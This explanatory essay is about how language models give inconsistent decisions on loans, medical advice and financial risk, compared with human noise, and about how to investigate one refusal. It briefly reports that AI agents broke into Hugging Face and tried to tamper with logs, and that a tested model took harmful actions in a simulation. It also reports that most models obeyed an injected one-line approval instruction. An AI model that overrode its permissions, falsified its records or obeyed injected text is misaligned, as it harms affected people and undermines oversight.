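| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Dramatic language had the largest effect, making the models more likely to tell patients to stay at home. However, the researchers used Llama-3-8B to rewrite messages in a dramatic or uncertain tone, and it may have slightly changed the symptoms. A simple program added the extra spaces, so the reported symptoms stayed the same. The spaces are therefore better evidence that these models respond to irrelevant features, even though their effect was half as large.

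Effects on advice about whether to see a clinician were smaller, at 5.4 points for dramatic language and 0.9 for extra spaces. Gourabathina and colleagues also report that, under most changes, models were more likely to wrongly stop recommending a visit for women than for men.

In a separate test with simulated conversations about exam cases, every change lowered diagnostic accuracy by 5 to 9 points. Capital letters and typing errors lowered it about as much as removing the patient's gender. Because such different edits had similar effects, the altered cases may have shared some other difference from the originals.

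*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a comparison of models with physicians, also links tone to worse advice. Four general-purpose models were on average 8.2 to 18.5 points less accurate on messages with an altered tone, whereas MedGemma, a model specialised for medicine, lost only 2.4 points. The altered messages covered fewer groups of patients than the baseline messages, so some of the difference may come from the patients rather than the tone.

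Irrelevant details can also shift a medical score. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, asked four models to rate 50 invented psychiatric patients' risk of hospitalisation. Each profile had 15 relevant features, and the researchers added up to 50 irrelevant ones, such as eye colour and whether the patient liked chocolate. As they added more, GPT-4o mini's scores moved further from their starting point under all four prompt styles, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's showed no reliable trend under most of them.

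Panda and colleagues also found differences between the prompt styles, but these are harder to interpret because one style told the model to emphasise vulnerability. A clinician given that instruction might reasonably give a different score too.

### Labels, languages and points of view

Attaching a name or nationality to a text can change a model's judgment of it. *The Paradox of Robustness* cites a 2025 study by Germani and Spitale in which four models largely agreed about texts with no stated source. The models' evaluations shifted considerably when a label attributed the same texts to, for example, "a person from China".

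The language of a request can also matter. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six models, now old, to act as a personal assistant and decide whether the user should accept money to wait an extra 60 minutes for an appointment. They varied the payment and estimated the amount at which each model would accept half the time. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | English, about "the user" | English, written as "I" | French | Dutch | Chinese |
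|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €1.19 | €0.37 | €0.52 | €0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €0.92 | €6.14 | €1.72 | over €1,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.41 | €3.95 | €2.59 | €4.26 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €2.49 | €7.40 | €10.88 | €4.76 |

Given an offer of €3, GPT-4o would probably decline if the prompt described "the user" and accept if the user wrote in the first person, while DeepSeek V3 would probably do the reverse. Because the direction of the effect depends on the model, a deployer cannot correct for it with a general rule. The prompt's language may carry some relevant information, because people in different countries face different prices and wages. That could explain a modest change, but hardly Llama's refusal to accept €1,000 when prompted in Chinese.

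In the same test, describing the user as female lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's price from €11.09 to €8.87, and describing the user as male lowered it to €8.57. Mentioning a gender changed the price far more than switching between genders did. Auditors who tested only the female label could easily mistake the drop for a difference in how the model treats women and men.

Other additions may be relevant to the judgment. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often models blamed the narrator of a personal story. Adding that other people had said the narrator was wrong produced the largest shift, 4.3 percentage points. Self-justifying language made models blame the narrator 1.9 points more often. A human reader might also treat other people's disapproval as weak evidence about what happened, so the first result doesn't necessarily show a fault.

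### Hardship stories that change almost nothing

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *The Paradox of Robustness*, by Chun and Elkins, who also ran the test of "should" and "should not". They had eight models apply written rules to nine cases involving loans, triage and grade appeals. Adding an emotional hardship story lowered the approval rate by an average of 0.1 percentage points, compared with adding a neutral passage of similar length.

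Few individual decisions changed either. Decisions differed in only 194 of 6,734 matched pairs (2.9%), split fairly evenly between the two directions. More intense stories had no more effect than mild ones.

The models may only have been following instructions, because the prompts labelled the stories as inadmissible. To test this, Chun and Elkins removed the label and the instruction. In another test, they also removed the rule against considering stories and placed the story among the facts. The table shows these and other variations.

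| Test | Change in approval rate (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | −0.1 | −1.7 to +1.4 |
| Temperature 0, six models | −0.1 | −2.3 to +2.1 |
| No instruction about the story | +1.0 | −2.5 to +4.6 |
| Story among the facts, no rule against stories | +2.4 | −1.1 to +5.8 |
| Cases with no clear right answer | +2.3 | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Stories that another model wrote to be persuasive | +0.6 | −3.6 to +4.8 |
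| Immigration cases | +0.8 | +0.4 to +1.1 |

Chun and Elkins conclude that the models stayed robust throughout, but the evidence is weaker for four of the seven results. Those four are compatible with no effect, but also with an increase of 4 to 7 points. Only the main test, the test at temperature 0 and the immigration cases have intervals entirely within the study's 3-point limit for a negligible effect.

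In the test with persuasive stories, 43.2% of the paired decisions differed, compared with 2.9% in the main test. The method of pairing may explain the gap. Three of the nine cases called for a favourable decision, so decisions paired at random across the cases would differ about 44% of the time. Either way, this test can't confirm that individual decisions stayed the same.

Other checks support the main finding. Models might have memorised common thresholds, such as a minimum credit score of 680, so Chun and Elkins tried unusual ones, such as 723. The stories still had no effect in any combination of model and case. Every reasoning trace from one model, DeepSeek R1, mentioned the story and described it as irrelevant before applying the rules.

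However, seven of the eight models complied when the researchers inserted a one-line instruction to approve regardless of the rules, and the decision rate moved by about 51 points. A hidden command is therefore a greater risk than a sad story for a bank that pastes an applicant's own words into its prompt.

### Why the results differ

A clear rule can make a decision much harder to change. Suppose a hardship story adds 0.5 to the log-odds of approval. If a lending rule puts the log-odds of refusal at 4, the story lowers the chance of refusal from 98% to 97%. If the model is asked only for an overall judgment and the log-odds of refusal are 0.3, the same story lowers the chance of refusal from 57% to 45%, making approval more likely than refusal.

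Most cases in *The Paradox of Robustness* resemble the first situation. The mortgage applicant described earlier misses the credit-score threshold no matter how she tells her story. FrameBench-HPS resembles the second, because it has no rule for deciding whether, say, a 60% chance of success justifies a treatment. The order of options also mattered most in close cases, so the same mechanism could explain both sets of results.

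There is little direct evidence on how hardship stories affect close cases. In one grade appeal, where the decision depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress", approvals were 8.2 points higher with the story. The interval runs from −1.5 to +17.9, and the researchers tested several cases, so the difference could be due to chance.

The kind of change probably matters too. A hardship story leaves the deciding fact unchanged, while gain and loss wordings change how that fact is stated, and "should not" changes the question. Chun and Elkins tested two models with the same names in both of their studies. Stories changed Claude Haiku 4.5's approvals by −0.2 points and GPT-5 mini's by +0.7, yet their indexes for the moral dilemmas were 0.71 and 0.34. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the results make it unlikely that a model is either stable or unstable in general.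 They can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the kind of change, because the studies differed in both.

Newer models may be steadier, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-4o-mini had by far the highest rate in FrameBench-HPS, while GPT-5 (33.4%) did no better than the older GPT-4.1-mini (29.2%). The medical studies mostly used models that have since been replaced, so their numbers may be too high for current systems.

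Explicit rules are the best-supported explanation. A bank that applies numerical thresholds can expect hardship stories to have little effect on most of its decisions. If a bank instead asks a model to weigh the whole application, it should expect wording to affect decisions about borderline applicants, and should test for this effect.

### When the person's own answer changes

Researchers chose the wording in the tests so far. But people also describe themselves differently from day to day, and even a model that ignored wording completely would react to those differences.

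Financial advisers usually ask clients how much risk they are willing to take. The US Survey of Consumer Finances asks this too, with four possible answers, and 41% of households changed their answer between 2007 and 2009. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) took 800 of these households and asked seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, what share of each household's savings should be in stocks. They wrote two versions of the prompt for each household, with the same age, income and wealth from 2007, and changed only the answer about risk.

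Depending on the model, the recommended share in stocks moved by 10.5 to 16.3 percentage points on average. Among households whose answer had changed, it moved by 24 to 35 points. For someone with $50,000 in savings, a 30-point change would move $15,000 into or out of stocks. Repeating the same prompt moved the share by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

Some people may really have become more cautious after the 2008 financial crisis. Bakshi and colleagues therefore used a second sample of 171 people who had rated their willingness to take risks twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between. The recommended share still moved by 11.2 to 17.7 points.

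Financial advice should depend on the client's answer about risk. But someone with the same attitude to risk may tick a different box on a different day for incidental reasons. An adviser should therefore take the answer into account, but give it less weight than if it were an exact measure of that attitude.

A standard formula from the theory of psychological testing gives a rough idea of how strongly:

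estimated attitude = m + λ(x − m), where λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here x is the client's answer, and m is the answer that her age, income and other facts predict. The reliability ρ is the correlation between people's first and second answers, and R² is the share of the variation in answers that the other facts explain. In the survey, ρ was 0.47 and R² was 0.21, so λ = 0.26 / 0.79 = 0.33. If a client's facts predict level 2 on the four-level scale and she chooses level 3, the best estimate of her attitude is about 2.33.

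By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have. The comparison assumes that a model's advice reflects its true view of how attitude should matter when the prompt describes the answer as very reliable. It also depends on ρ. If the true reliability were 0.8, six models would still overreact by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 would roughly match the formula.

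The instability was largest for clients under 40, whose average movement was 20.4 points, compared with 10.0 for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models also gave their answers more weight.

Warning the models that answers about risk are unreliable made most of them steadier. It also had a serious side effect, raising the recommended share in stocks from 4% to 22% for clients who had refused any financial risk. If those clients meant what they said, the warning led the models to override their wishes.

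Asking the client works much better. In another test, Bakshi and colleagues gave each of 200 households a new answer one level away from its previous one. The adviser then asked one fixed question about the difference, and the client gave a scripted reply. In one version, the client said the new answer was a mistake. In another, the client said the change was deliberate.

| What the adviser does | How far advice moves if the new answer was a mistake | Share of the normal response kept if the change was deliberate |
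|---|---|---|
| Advises at once | 33.5 points | 100% |
| Receives a warning that answers are unreliable | 17.8 points | 52% |
| Asks one question | 1.9 points | 112% |

The warning weakens the response to every change, whether or not the client means it. Asking the question separates mistakes from real changes. Putting the question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well as a conversation, so the improvement came from the extra information, not the conversation itself.

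This test was favourable because the researchers supplied the question and the client's reply was always clear, while a real client might be just as unsure the second time. A lender is in a better position, because it can check many of an applicant's answers against payslips and bank records. If she reports a different income from last month's, the lender can ask why before the model decides.

### Telling a model that it is responsible

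A sentence in the prompt about who is responsible for a loan decision is another input that should not matter, because responsibility does not affect whether the applicant qualifies. A deployer might still add such a sentence in the hope of more careful decisions.

*Audit Without Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1 Mini and a Claude model had to decide whether to escalate problems. Some prompts included a paragraph saying that the model was individually responsible, and others included one saying that the responsibility was collective. The researchers used three wordings of the responsibility paragraph and scored how well the models distinguished real problems from false alarms.

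In the paper's responsibility cases, the Claude model scored 9.6, 5.2 or 2.8 points higher with individual responsibility, depending on the wording. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 9.3 points higher with the most emphatic wording, which stressed three times that the duty was the model's own. With the other two wordings, it caught problems at a rate 4 to 5 points higher, but its false alarm rate rose about as much, so it escalated more readily without getting better at judging when to escalate. In the documentation cases, individual responsibility lowered both models' scores by 3.0 to 6.2 points under every wording.

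The three wordings differed in emphasis more than in content, so some of the benefit may have come from the insistent tone rather than the idea of being responsible. A bank that wanted to add such a sentence to its lending prompt could test it by rerunning past applications with the sentence, without it, and with an equally emphatic sentence about something else.

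## Is an inconsistent machine worse than an inconsistent person?

Without its model, the bank would have to give the loan application to an underwriter, and underwriters disagree with each other too. The model's 62 refusals and 38 approvals should therefore be compared with how consistently people decide identical cases, not with perfect consistency.

### How much professionals disagree

Much of the best-known evidence comes from Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, who wrote the book *Noise*. Their newspaper article *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise.'* (2021) describes a 2015 study of 48 underwriters at a large insurance company. The median difference between underwriters' prices for an identical policy was 55%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. Quotes of $725 and $1,275, for example, differ by 55% of their average. Claims adjusters at the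 company differed by 43% on identical claims. Yet when the three asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected in expert judgments, the median answer was 10%.

Human judges vary as much as machines do. In a survey by Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), reported in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, 208 US federal judges sentenced the same sixteen invented offenders. The average sentence was seven years, but two randomly chosen judges differed on the same crime by more than 3.5 years on average. Each judge received only seven pieces of information about each offender, so a fuller file might have reduced the disagreement.

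A Polish study suggests that people still sentence inconsistently when they have a fuller file. *Noise in judicial decision-making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025) used an exam in which 232 candidates for judicial posts had six and a half hours to sentence one defendant from a court file of over 100 pages. They had good reason to read carefully, because their careers depended on the result. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. Two candidates picked at random would choose different types of sentence about 61% of the time. However, the candidates were not experienced judges. Polish law also allows a range of sentences for the same offence, so many of the conflicting answers may have been lawful.

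### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise*, a summary of the book, divide noise into three parts:

- **Level noise** is the difference between people's average judgments. One judge is harsher than another across all cases.
- **Pattern noise** is the difference in how people respond to particular cases. A judge who is lenient overall may be harsh on repeat offenders.
- **Occasion noise** is the difference between one person's judgments of the same case at different times, for example because of tiredness or mood.

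Clancy and colleagues' results show how the parts can differ in size from one decision to another.

| Share of variation due to | Whether to imprison | Length of prison term | Length of supervision | Size of fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case | 37% | 45% | 1% | 4% |
| The judge's general severity | 10% | 21% | 55% | 38% |
| Combinations of judge and case, and other interactions | 53% | 34% | 44% | 58% |

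The middle row is level noise, and the last row is mostly pattern noise. For example, judges disagreed about how serious fraud is compared with bank robbery, and about how much the money lost should affect a fine. The last row also includes any occasion noise, which is impossible to separate from pattern noise because no judge sentenced the same offender twice.

The same data allow a rough estimate of these differences in years. After removing each judge's general severity and the average effect of each case, the remaining variance in prison terms was about 12, a standard deviation of 3.5 years. The variance of the judges' sixteen-case totals, divided by 16, was 116. The variance due to general severity is therefore (116 − 12) / 16 = 6.5, a standard deviation of 2.5 years. This fits Sibony and Sunstein's view that pattern noise is often the largest part of the noise.

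The split between 62 refusals and 38 approvals in the loan example corresponds to occasion noise. If two of the bank's branches use different templates and one refuses more people overall, the difference is level noise. If the templates also rank applicants differently, that is pattern noise.

Sibony and Sunstein call algorithms "noise-free" because the same inputs should produce the same outputs. That is true of a fixed scoring formula, but many hosted language models can give different outputs for the same input, as the repeat baselines showed.

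Replacing many underwriters with one model removes the differences between underwriters, but it replaces that noise with a consistent bias that affects every applicant. Average accuracy might not change. Mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance of the noise, so a bias of three points adds as much error as noise with a standard deviation of three points. But the change can matter a great deal to an applicant whom the model rates too low, since no other underwriter will see her file.

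### Do judges decide differently before lunch?

The most famous example of occasion noise comes from Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso's 2011 study of 1,112 parole rulings by eight Israeli judges. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break.

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard objected that the order of the cases was not random. The boards tried to finish all the prisoners from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, tended to come last. The original team replied that the pattern remained after they allowed for these factors. Glöckner's later simulations showed that sensible planning could also produce part of the drop in favourable rulings. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will make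 more unfavourable rulings then. The study is therefore weak evidence that hunger makes judges refuse requests they would otherwise approve, although tiredness or hunger may still have some effect.

Other evidence suggests that earlier cases can influence human judges, as they can influence a model that reads twenty applications in one request. According to Psyche's *A lawyer's view of irrelevant influences in the courtroom*, US asylum judges appear to commit the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely next.

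Occasion noise is hard to measure in people because a judge who sees the same prisoner twice will probably remember the first decision. The bank's investigator can send the model the same file 100 times without this problem. Machines may therefore seem more inconsistent than people partly because their inconsistency is easier to measure.

### People and models on the same questions

In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave people and five open models the same reworded instructions for rating how offensive a text is and for naming the emotion in it. Ten people answered each combination of text and instructions, and each person saw only one version of the instructions per task. Each model answered 100 times. The researchers measured how much each rewording changed the distribution of answers, on a scale where 0 means no change.

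| Change to the offensiveness instructions | Five models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Different conjunction in the list of labels | 0.03–0.10 | 0.31 |
| "Be careful with your answer" | 0.04–0.15 | 0.30 |
| Labels in capitals | 0.11–0.45 | 0.30 |
| Labels in reverse order | 0.18–0.48 | 0.32 |
| Labels that divide the scale differently | 0.35–0.57 | 0.35 |

Across both tasks, the average score was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models, with higher scores meaning less stable answers. Li and colleagues suspect that small samples raised the human figures, since two groups of ten people would give somewhat different answers even with identical instructions. The table supports this suspicion, because even trivial changes score about 0.30 for people. The more important difference is that scores barely varied from one change to another for people (a standard deviation of 0.03) but varied widely for models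 (0.14).

Statistical tests found a shift in people's answers for five of nine changes in the offensiveness task, including reversed labels, and for three of nine in the emotion task, including typing errors in the labels. So incidental inputs affect people too, but these models were more sensitive to some of them. All five models are now old, and the largest was among the most consistent, so current systems may do better.

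In one study of repeated decisions, however, people varied more than models. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) compared people with three models in an auction game where the player, as the seller, sets a minimum price in each of 60 rounds. People's prices had a standard deviation of 23.3, compared with 7.6 to 11.7 for the models. Average profits were almost the same, at 32.8 for people and 33.0 to 34.5 for the models. Rerunning the models produced price sequences that correlated above 0.99 with the originals, and the results stayed consistent at temperatures from 0 to 1.

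Not all of the human variation was noise, because the number of bidders and the range of their bids changed between rounds, and players could reasonably respond to those changes. The models' figures come from 40 simulated players per model, each with a different age, gender and field of study, but these descriptions evidently do not make one model vary like 40 people.

A university summary of the study, NTU's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, adds that models often reacted more sharply than people to small changes in a scenario. This would fit the results for reworded instructions. But the paper itself emphasises the models' stable and conservative strategies, so this claim is less certain than the finding of low variability.

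Some disagreement comes from the question rather than from whoever answers it. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified texts from 14 political science studies using the same written rules as 13 models and 165 crowd workers. Recent models agreed with the three researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, and more often than the crowd workers did. When the researchers disagreed about a text, the models also tended to disagree. Clarifying a vague rule increased agreement among people and between people and models.

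Nakamura and colleagues therefore suggest using disagreement among several models to choose which texts a person should review. A bank could try this with loan applications. It might find borderline cases that a single model's stated confidence would miss, as happened with reordered options. Someone would first have to test this on lending decisions.

### One arbitrary system, many institutions

Human inconsistency gives the applicant one advantage, since another bank's underwriter may judge her differently. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision is not wrong in itself. On their account, an employer with an odd hiring rule does little harm if applicants can go elsewhere. But if every employer uses the same system, its arbitrary features can shut the same person out everywhere.

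*The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the possible scale with the recruitment company HireVue, whose clients include more than a third of the 100 largest US companies. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that employers can also lose, because companies that share recruiting software can end up with weaker hires than if each used its own.

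Creel and Hellman's argument concerns a system that repeats its arbitrary choice. A language model that draws at random on each run can give the same applicant different answers. Suppose the loan applicant applies to ten banks.

| How the ten banks decide | Chance that all ten refuse her | Expected refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Same model and template, new random draw at each bank | 0.8% | 6.2 |
| One draw with a 62% chance of refusal, copied by every bank | 62% | 6.2 |
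| Same model at temperature 0, debts first at every bank | 100% | 10 |
| Same model at temperature 0, income first at five banks | 0% | 5 |

The first two arrangements produce the same average number of refusals, but only the second is likely to exclude her completely. With new draws, the chance that all ten banks refuse her is 0.62^10, or 0.8%. If all the banks list debts first, setting the temperature to 0 makes each one consistent and leaves her with no loan. So the usual remedy for inconsistency can worsen the harm that concerns Creel and Hellman. Different templates at different banks would help her even without randomness.

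New draws mainly help people near the borderline. If the shared model gave her a 95% chance of refusal, all ten banks would still refuse her 60% of the time. The protection would also weaken if banks could see each other's refusals and counted them against her, because the draws would no longer be independent.

Randomness can work against people when a single bad result is enough to harm them. Suppose the ten banks run fraud checks instead, and any one of them can freeze a customer's money. If each check has a 12% chance of wrongly flagging her, there is a 72% chance that at least one will. A shared system at temperature 0 would clear her everywhere. The argument for spreading chances therefore works for loans and jobs, where one acceptance may be enough, but not for accusations.

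*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, distinguishes controlled randomness from uncontrolled arbitrariness. It cites several proposals to use controlled randomness to reduce the chance that every decision-maker rejects the same people. The variation in the loan example is uncontrolled, because nobody chose the 62% or checked that similar applicants have similar odds.

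### Equally accurate models, different people

Even a system that never contradicts itself may depend on an arbitrary choice made during development, as with the two equally accurate prompts that gave different results for 200 applicants. When equally accurate models give conflicting predictions, researchers call it predictive multiplicity.

Much of the evidence comes from predicting whether offenders will commit another crime. Meyer and colleagues cite estimates that, in the dataset of COMPAS, a US risk-scoring tool, multiplicity affected 44% of people when the models were simple linear ones and 69.4% when they were decision trees. Such figures can be much higher than the rate at which any two models disagree, just as the worst-case results for option order looked worse than the pairwise ones.

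In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. They built a dataset of about 17,500 releases and trained many similarly accurate models on it. They measured agreement as the chance that two models picked at random classify a person the same way. This is similar to the repeat baseline, but it measures agreement instead of disagreement and compares different models instead of repeated runs.

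Singh and Castillo found that good models agree much more in practice than in the theoretical worst case. Having many good models therefore doesn't by itself show that most individual results are arbitrary, and someone has to measure how many are in each system.

When the models disagree about a person, Singh and Castillo propose assigning the lowest risk that any of the models gives. This favours the prisoner, but it will also rate some people who later reoffend as low-risk. That is a drawback here because outside audits had already found that RisCanvi misses many people who reoffend.

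A bank could similarly approve anyone whom at least one of its equally accurate models approves, but it would have to fix the set of models in advance. If it instead reran one random model ten times and accepted any approval, the applicant with a 62% chance of refusal would get her loan 99% of the time, and many applicants who should be refused would get loans too.

### Reasons and lotteries

Some people think an arbitrary refusal can be harmful even when there are other lenders, because an institution owes each person a decision based on reasons that bear on her case. The applicant's debts explain why she was near the borderline, but not why she was refused when someone with identical debts got a loan.

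The strength of this objection depends on whether the bank's policy settles the case. If the policy requires approval, every refusal is a mistake, and giving all applicants the same chance of a mistake does not make it acceptable. If the policy leaves the choice open, as with the borderline applicant in *MIRAGE*, there may be no further reason to approve or refuse. The bank then has to break the tie, and a random draw is one honest way to do it.

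Meyer and colleagues note that people usually regard lotteries as a fair way to divide limited resources. Suppose a bank can fund 50 loans and 80 applicants meet the criteria equally well. If it announces a draw, each applicant has a 62.5% chance, and an outsider can check that the bank followed its procedure. The draw would be harder to defend if the bank had money for all 80, because it would be turning people away for no reason.

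The language model's hidden lottery lacks the features that make the announced draw fair. An applicant's odds change with the layout of the application, the applications may not be equally good, and the refusal letter presents the result as a judgment on the applicant's finances. An employee could also rig the lottery by resubmitting a friend's application until the model approved it. With debts listed first, this would take fewer than three attempts on average.

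Unpredictable decisions are also harder to plan for. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* points out that when people's results depend on an arbitrary choice of model, they cannot use the patterns they observe to work out which applications are worth their effort. An applicant who pays off a debt after a refusal may find that the next model would have approved her anyway, or that it refuses her for a different reason.

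Chance also affects decisions in human institutions. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe sentencing as "in part a lottery", because the punishment depends on which judge gets the case and on the judge's state of mind that day. A defendant usually cannot find out what another judge would have decided. The bank can estimate its model's odds for each applicant in a few minutes, so it has less excuse for leaving them hidden.

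### What the public thinks

Meyer and colleagues told crowd workers that two equally accurate models can disagree about the same person, then asked them about eight uses of AI. Learning this had little effect on whether participants thought it appropriate to use a model at all, but it made them more likely to think the outcomes might be unfair.

The participants then compared six ways to decide when the models disagree: let a human expert decide, train a more complex model, give the person the good outcome, give the bad outcome, keep the original model's answer, or choose at random. They preferred the human expert and liked random choice least, even though some philosophers recommend it. They strongly opposed keeping the original model's answer, which is the usual practice. Their preferences varied with the stakes and whether the decision was a reward or a punishment.

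The survey shows what people are likely to accept, which matters to a bank that wants its customers' trust, but it can't show whether they are right about what is fair. Participants judged disagreement between two models and might feel differently about one model that disagrees with itself. They may also have imagined an expert who would find the correct answer. Evidence from insurers and courts suggests that two experts could easily disagree about the same borderline file, in which case the applicant's result would depend on which expert received it. A bank that follows the public's preference should therefore measure how often two underwriters disagree when they separately decide a sample of these files, just as it would measure the model's consistency.

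## What can rerunning a system show about one harmful decision?

The bank refused the loan applicant once, and she wants to know why. An investigator can rerun the model on her file if the bank kept enough information to repeat the request.

### Reconstructing the decision

The applicant's own words are only a small part of what an investigator needs.

| What the bank must have kept | What can go wrong without it |
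|---|---|
| The full text sent to the model, including standing instructions, the date and any earlier conversation | The investigator has to guess whether debts came before income |
| The dated model version | A general name may now lead to a different model |
| The settings, such as temperature, seed and any threshold | The same model may refuse at a different rate |
| The result of every search or look-up | Today's credit record may differ from the original one |
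| The raw reply and the program that read it | A misread approval looks like a refusal by the model |
| The time of the request | Nobody can match the decision to an update or a fault |

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wants similar facts about incidents involving AI agents. It called for independent investigations after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the facts to establish, including the models involved, the conditions, and the active safeguards. The agents also tried to tamper with logs, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), so their records may be false. A deployer should therefore store its logs where the agent cannot change them.

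The investigator first reruns the unchanged request many times. If the original decision never reappears, either it was rare or something is missing from the reconstruction. The investigator then changes one feature of the request and alternates between running the original and the changed version.

If the model used tools, the investigator should supply the saved results instead of new ones. But if a changed request leads the model to search for something it did not look up originally, there will be no saved result to supply. *SchemeArena* (2026), a test of scheming by AI agents, avoids live services because they can change or disappear, and has another model invent the results. Invented results are fine for comparing models under equal conditions, but they are only a guess at what the new search would have found at the time of the original decision.

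If the supplier has withdrawn the model, the investigator can only test a successor, which cannot show why the original model acted as it did. In September 2026, Anthropic simulated an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had taken harmful actions during testing. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took such actions substantially less often, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the result to the real world.

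The server's state is usually lost too, including the other requests in the batch and any stored results. Reruns on a hosted model cannot reproduce the exact run that refused the applicant, but they can estimate how often the model refuses her, averaged over the server's states during the reruns.

### How likely is it that the order caused her refusal?

The applicant wants to know whether the bank would have approved her if her income had come first. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the probability that it would have the probability of necessity (PN). PN is the probability that an outcome would not have happened without a suspected cause, given that both happened.

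Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive limits on PN from experimental results. Let p be the refusal rate with debts first and q the rate with income first. Then

max(0, p − q) / p ≤ PN ≤ min(p, 1 − q) / p

With p = 0.62 and q = 0.18, the lower limit is 0.44 / 0.62 = 71% and the upper limit is 100%.

To see why, imagine replaying each of the 100 debts-first runs with the same luck but with income first. About 18 replays would end in refusal. If all 18 were among the original 62 refusals, the other 44 refusals (71%) would become approvals. If all 18 were instead among the 38 original approvals, all 62 refusals would become approvals. The experiment gives only the totals, so the share of refusals that would become approvals could be anywhere from about 71% to 100%.

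The limits assume that nothing else relevant differed between the two sets of runs, which Tian and Pearl call exogeneity. This assumption is reasonable if the runs alternate, because the investigator controls the order. The system used for the reruns must also match the one that made the original decision.

PN is exactly 71% if we also assume monotonicity, which in the loan example means that putting income first never turns an approval into a refusal. This is plausible if the model decides by picking a single word, but less plausible if it reasons at length, because the new order could lead to a different argument and occasionally a worse result for the applicant.

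If the randomness in the replay were independent of the randomness in the original run, PN would be 82%, the ordinary approval rate with income first. But resending the original request unchanged would then produce an approval 38% of the time, so part of the 82% comes from the new random draw rather than the change in order.

All these figures describe refusals like the applicant's. Her own refusal was a single run, and the totals cannot show whether it depended on the order. If the bank ran its own model with repeatable arithmetic and had recorded the seed, an investigator could replay her run with income first. For a one-word answer, the replay would come close to settling whether the order changed the decision. In a longer answer, the same random numbers would soon be used to select from different words, so it would no longer be clear what keeping the randomness the same means.

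A system without randomness is simpler to analyze. The decision model imagined earlier refuses her only when debts come first, so the order was certainly necessary for the refusal.

The result also depends on which alternative layout is used for comparison. Suppose a third layout led to refusal 50% of the time. Compared with that layout, the debts-first order was necessary for at least (0.62 − 0.50) / 0.62 = 19% of refusals. A bank could make its template look harmless by comparing it with one that also leads to many refusals, so the investigator should choose the alternative before seeing any results.

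The 71% also has sampling error. With 100 runs of each version, a standard 95% interval for this lower limit is about 55% to 81%. With 1,000 runs of each and the same rates, it would be 67% to 75%. If ten runs of each version gave 6 refusals for one and 2 for the other, the interval would be 0 to 91%. More runs make the estimate of the lower limit more precise, but they don't close the gap between that limit and 100%.

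Tian and Pearl report that courts have often asked whether a suspected cause more than doubled the risk, because if it did, the probability of necessity (PN) must exceed 50%. The debts-first order multiplied the risk of refusal by 3.4, with an interval of about 2.2 to 5.4.

A smaller increase does not rule out a cause. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) gives an example that we can adapt to lending. Suppose a bank has equal numbers of self-employed and salaried applicants.

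| Applicants | Refused with debts first | Refused with income first |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 40% | 10% |
| Salaried | 10% | 80% |
| All | 25% | 45% |

Listing debts before income lowers the overall refusal rate. Yet at least 60% of the people refused with debts first would have been approved with income first, all of them self-employed. An investigator should therefore rerun the applicant's own file instead of relying on the bank's averages.

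Something can also cause an outcome without being necessary for it. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, discusses two assassins who shoot the same victim in the heart at the same moment. Neither could have prevented the death by not shooting, but each is responsible for it. Similarly, if the order of the facts and a badly worded instruction were each enough to produce a refusal, fixing only one would not prevent it. An investigator who tested only one feature at a time would wrongly conclude that neither caused the refusal.

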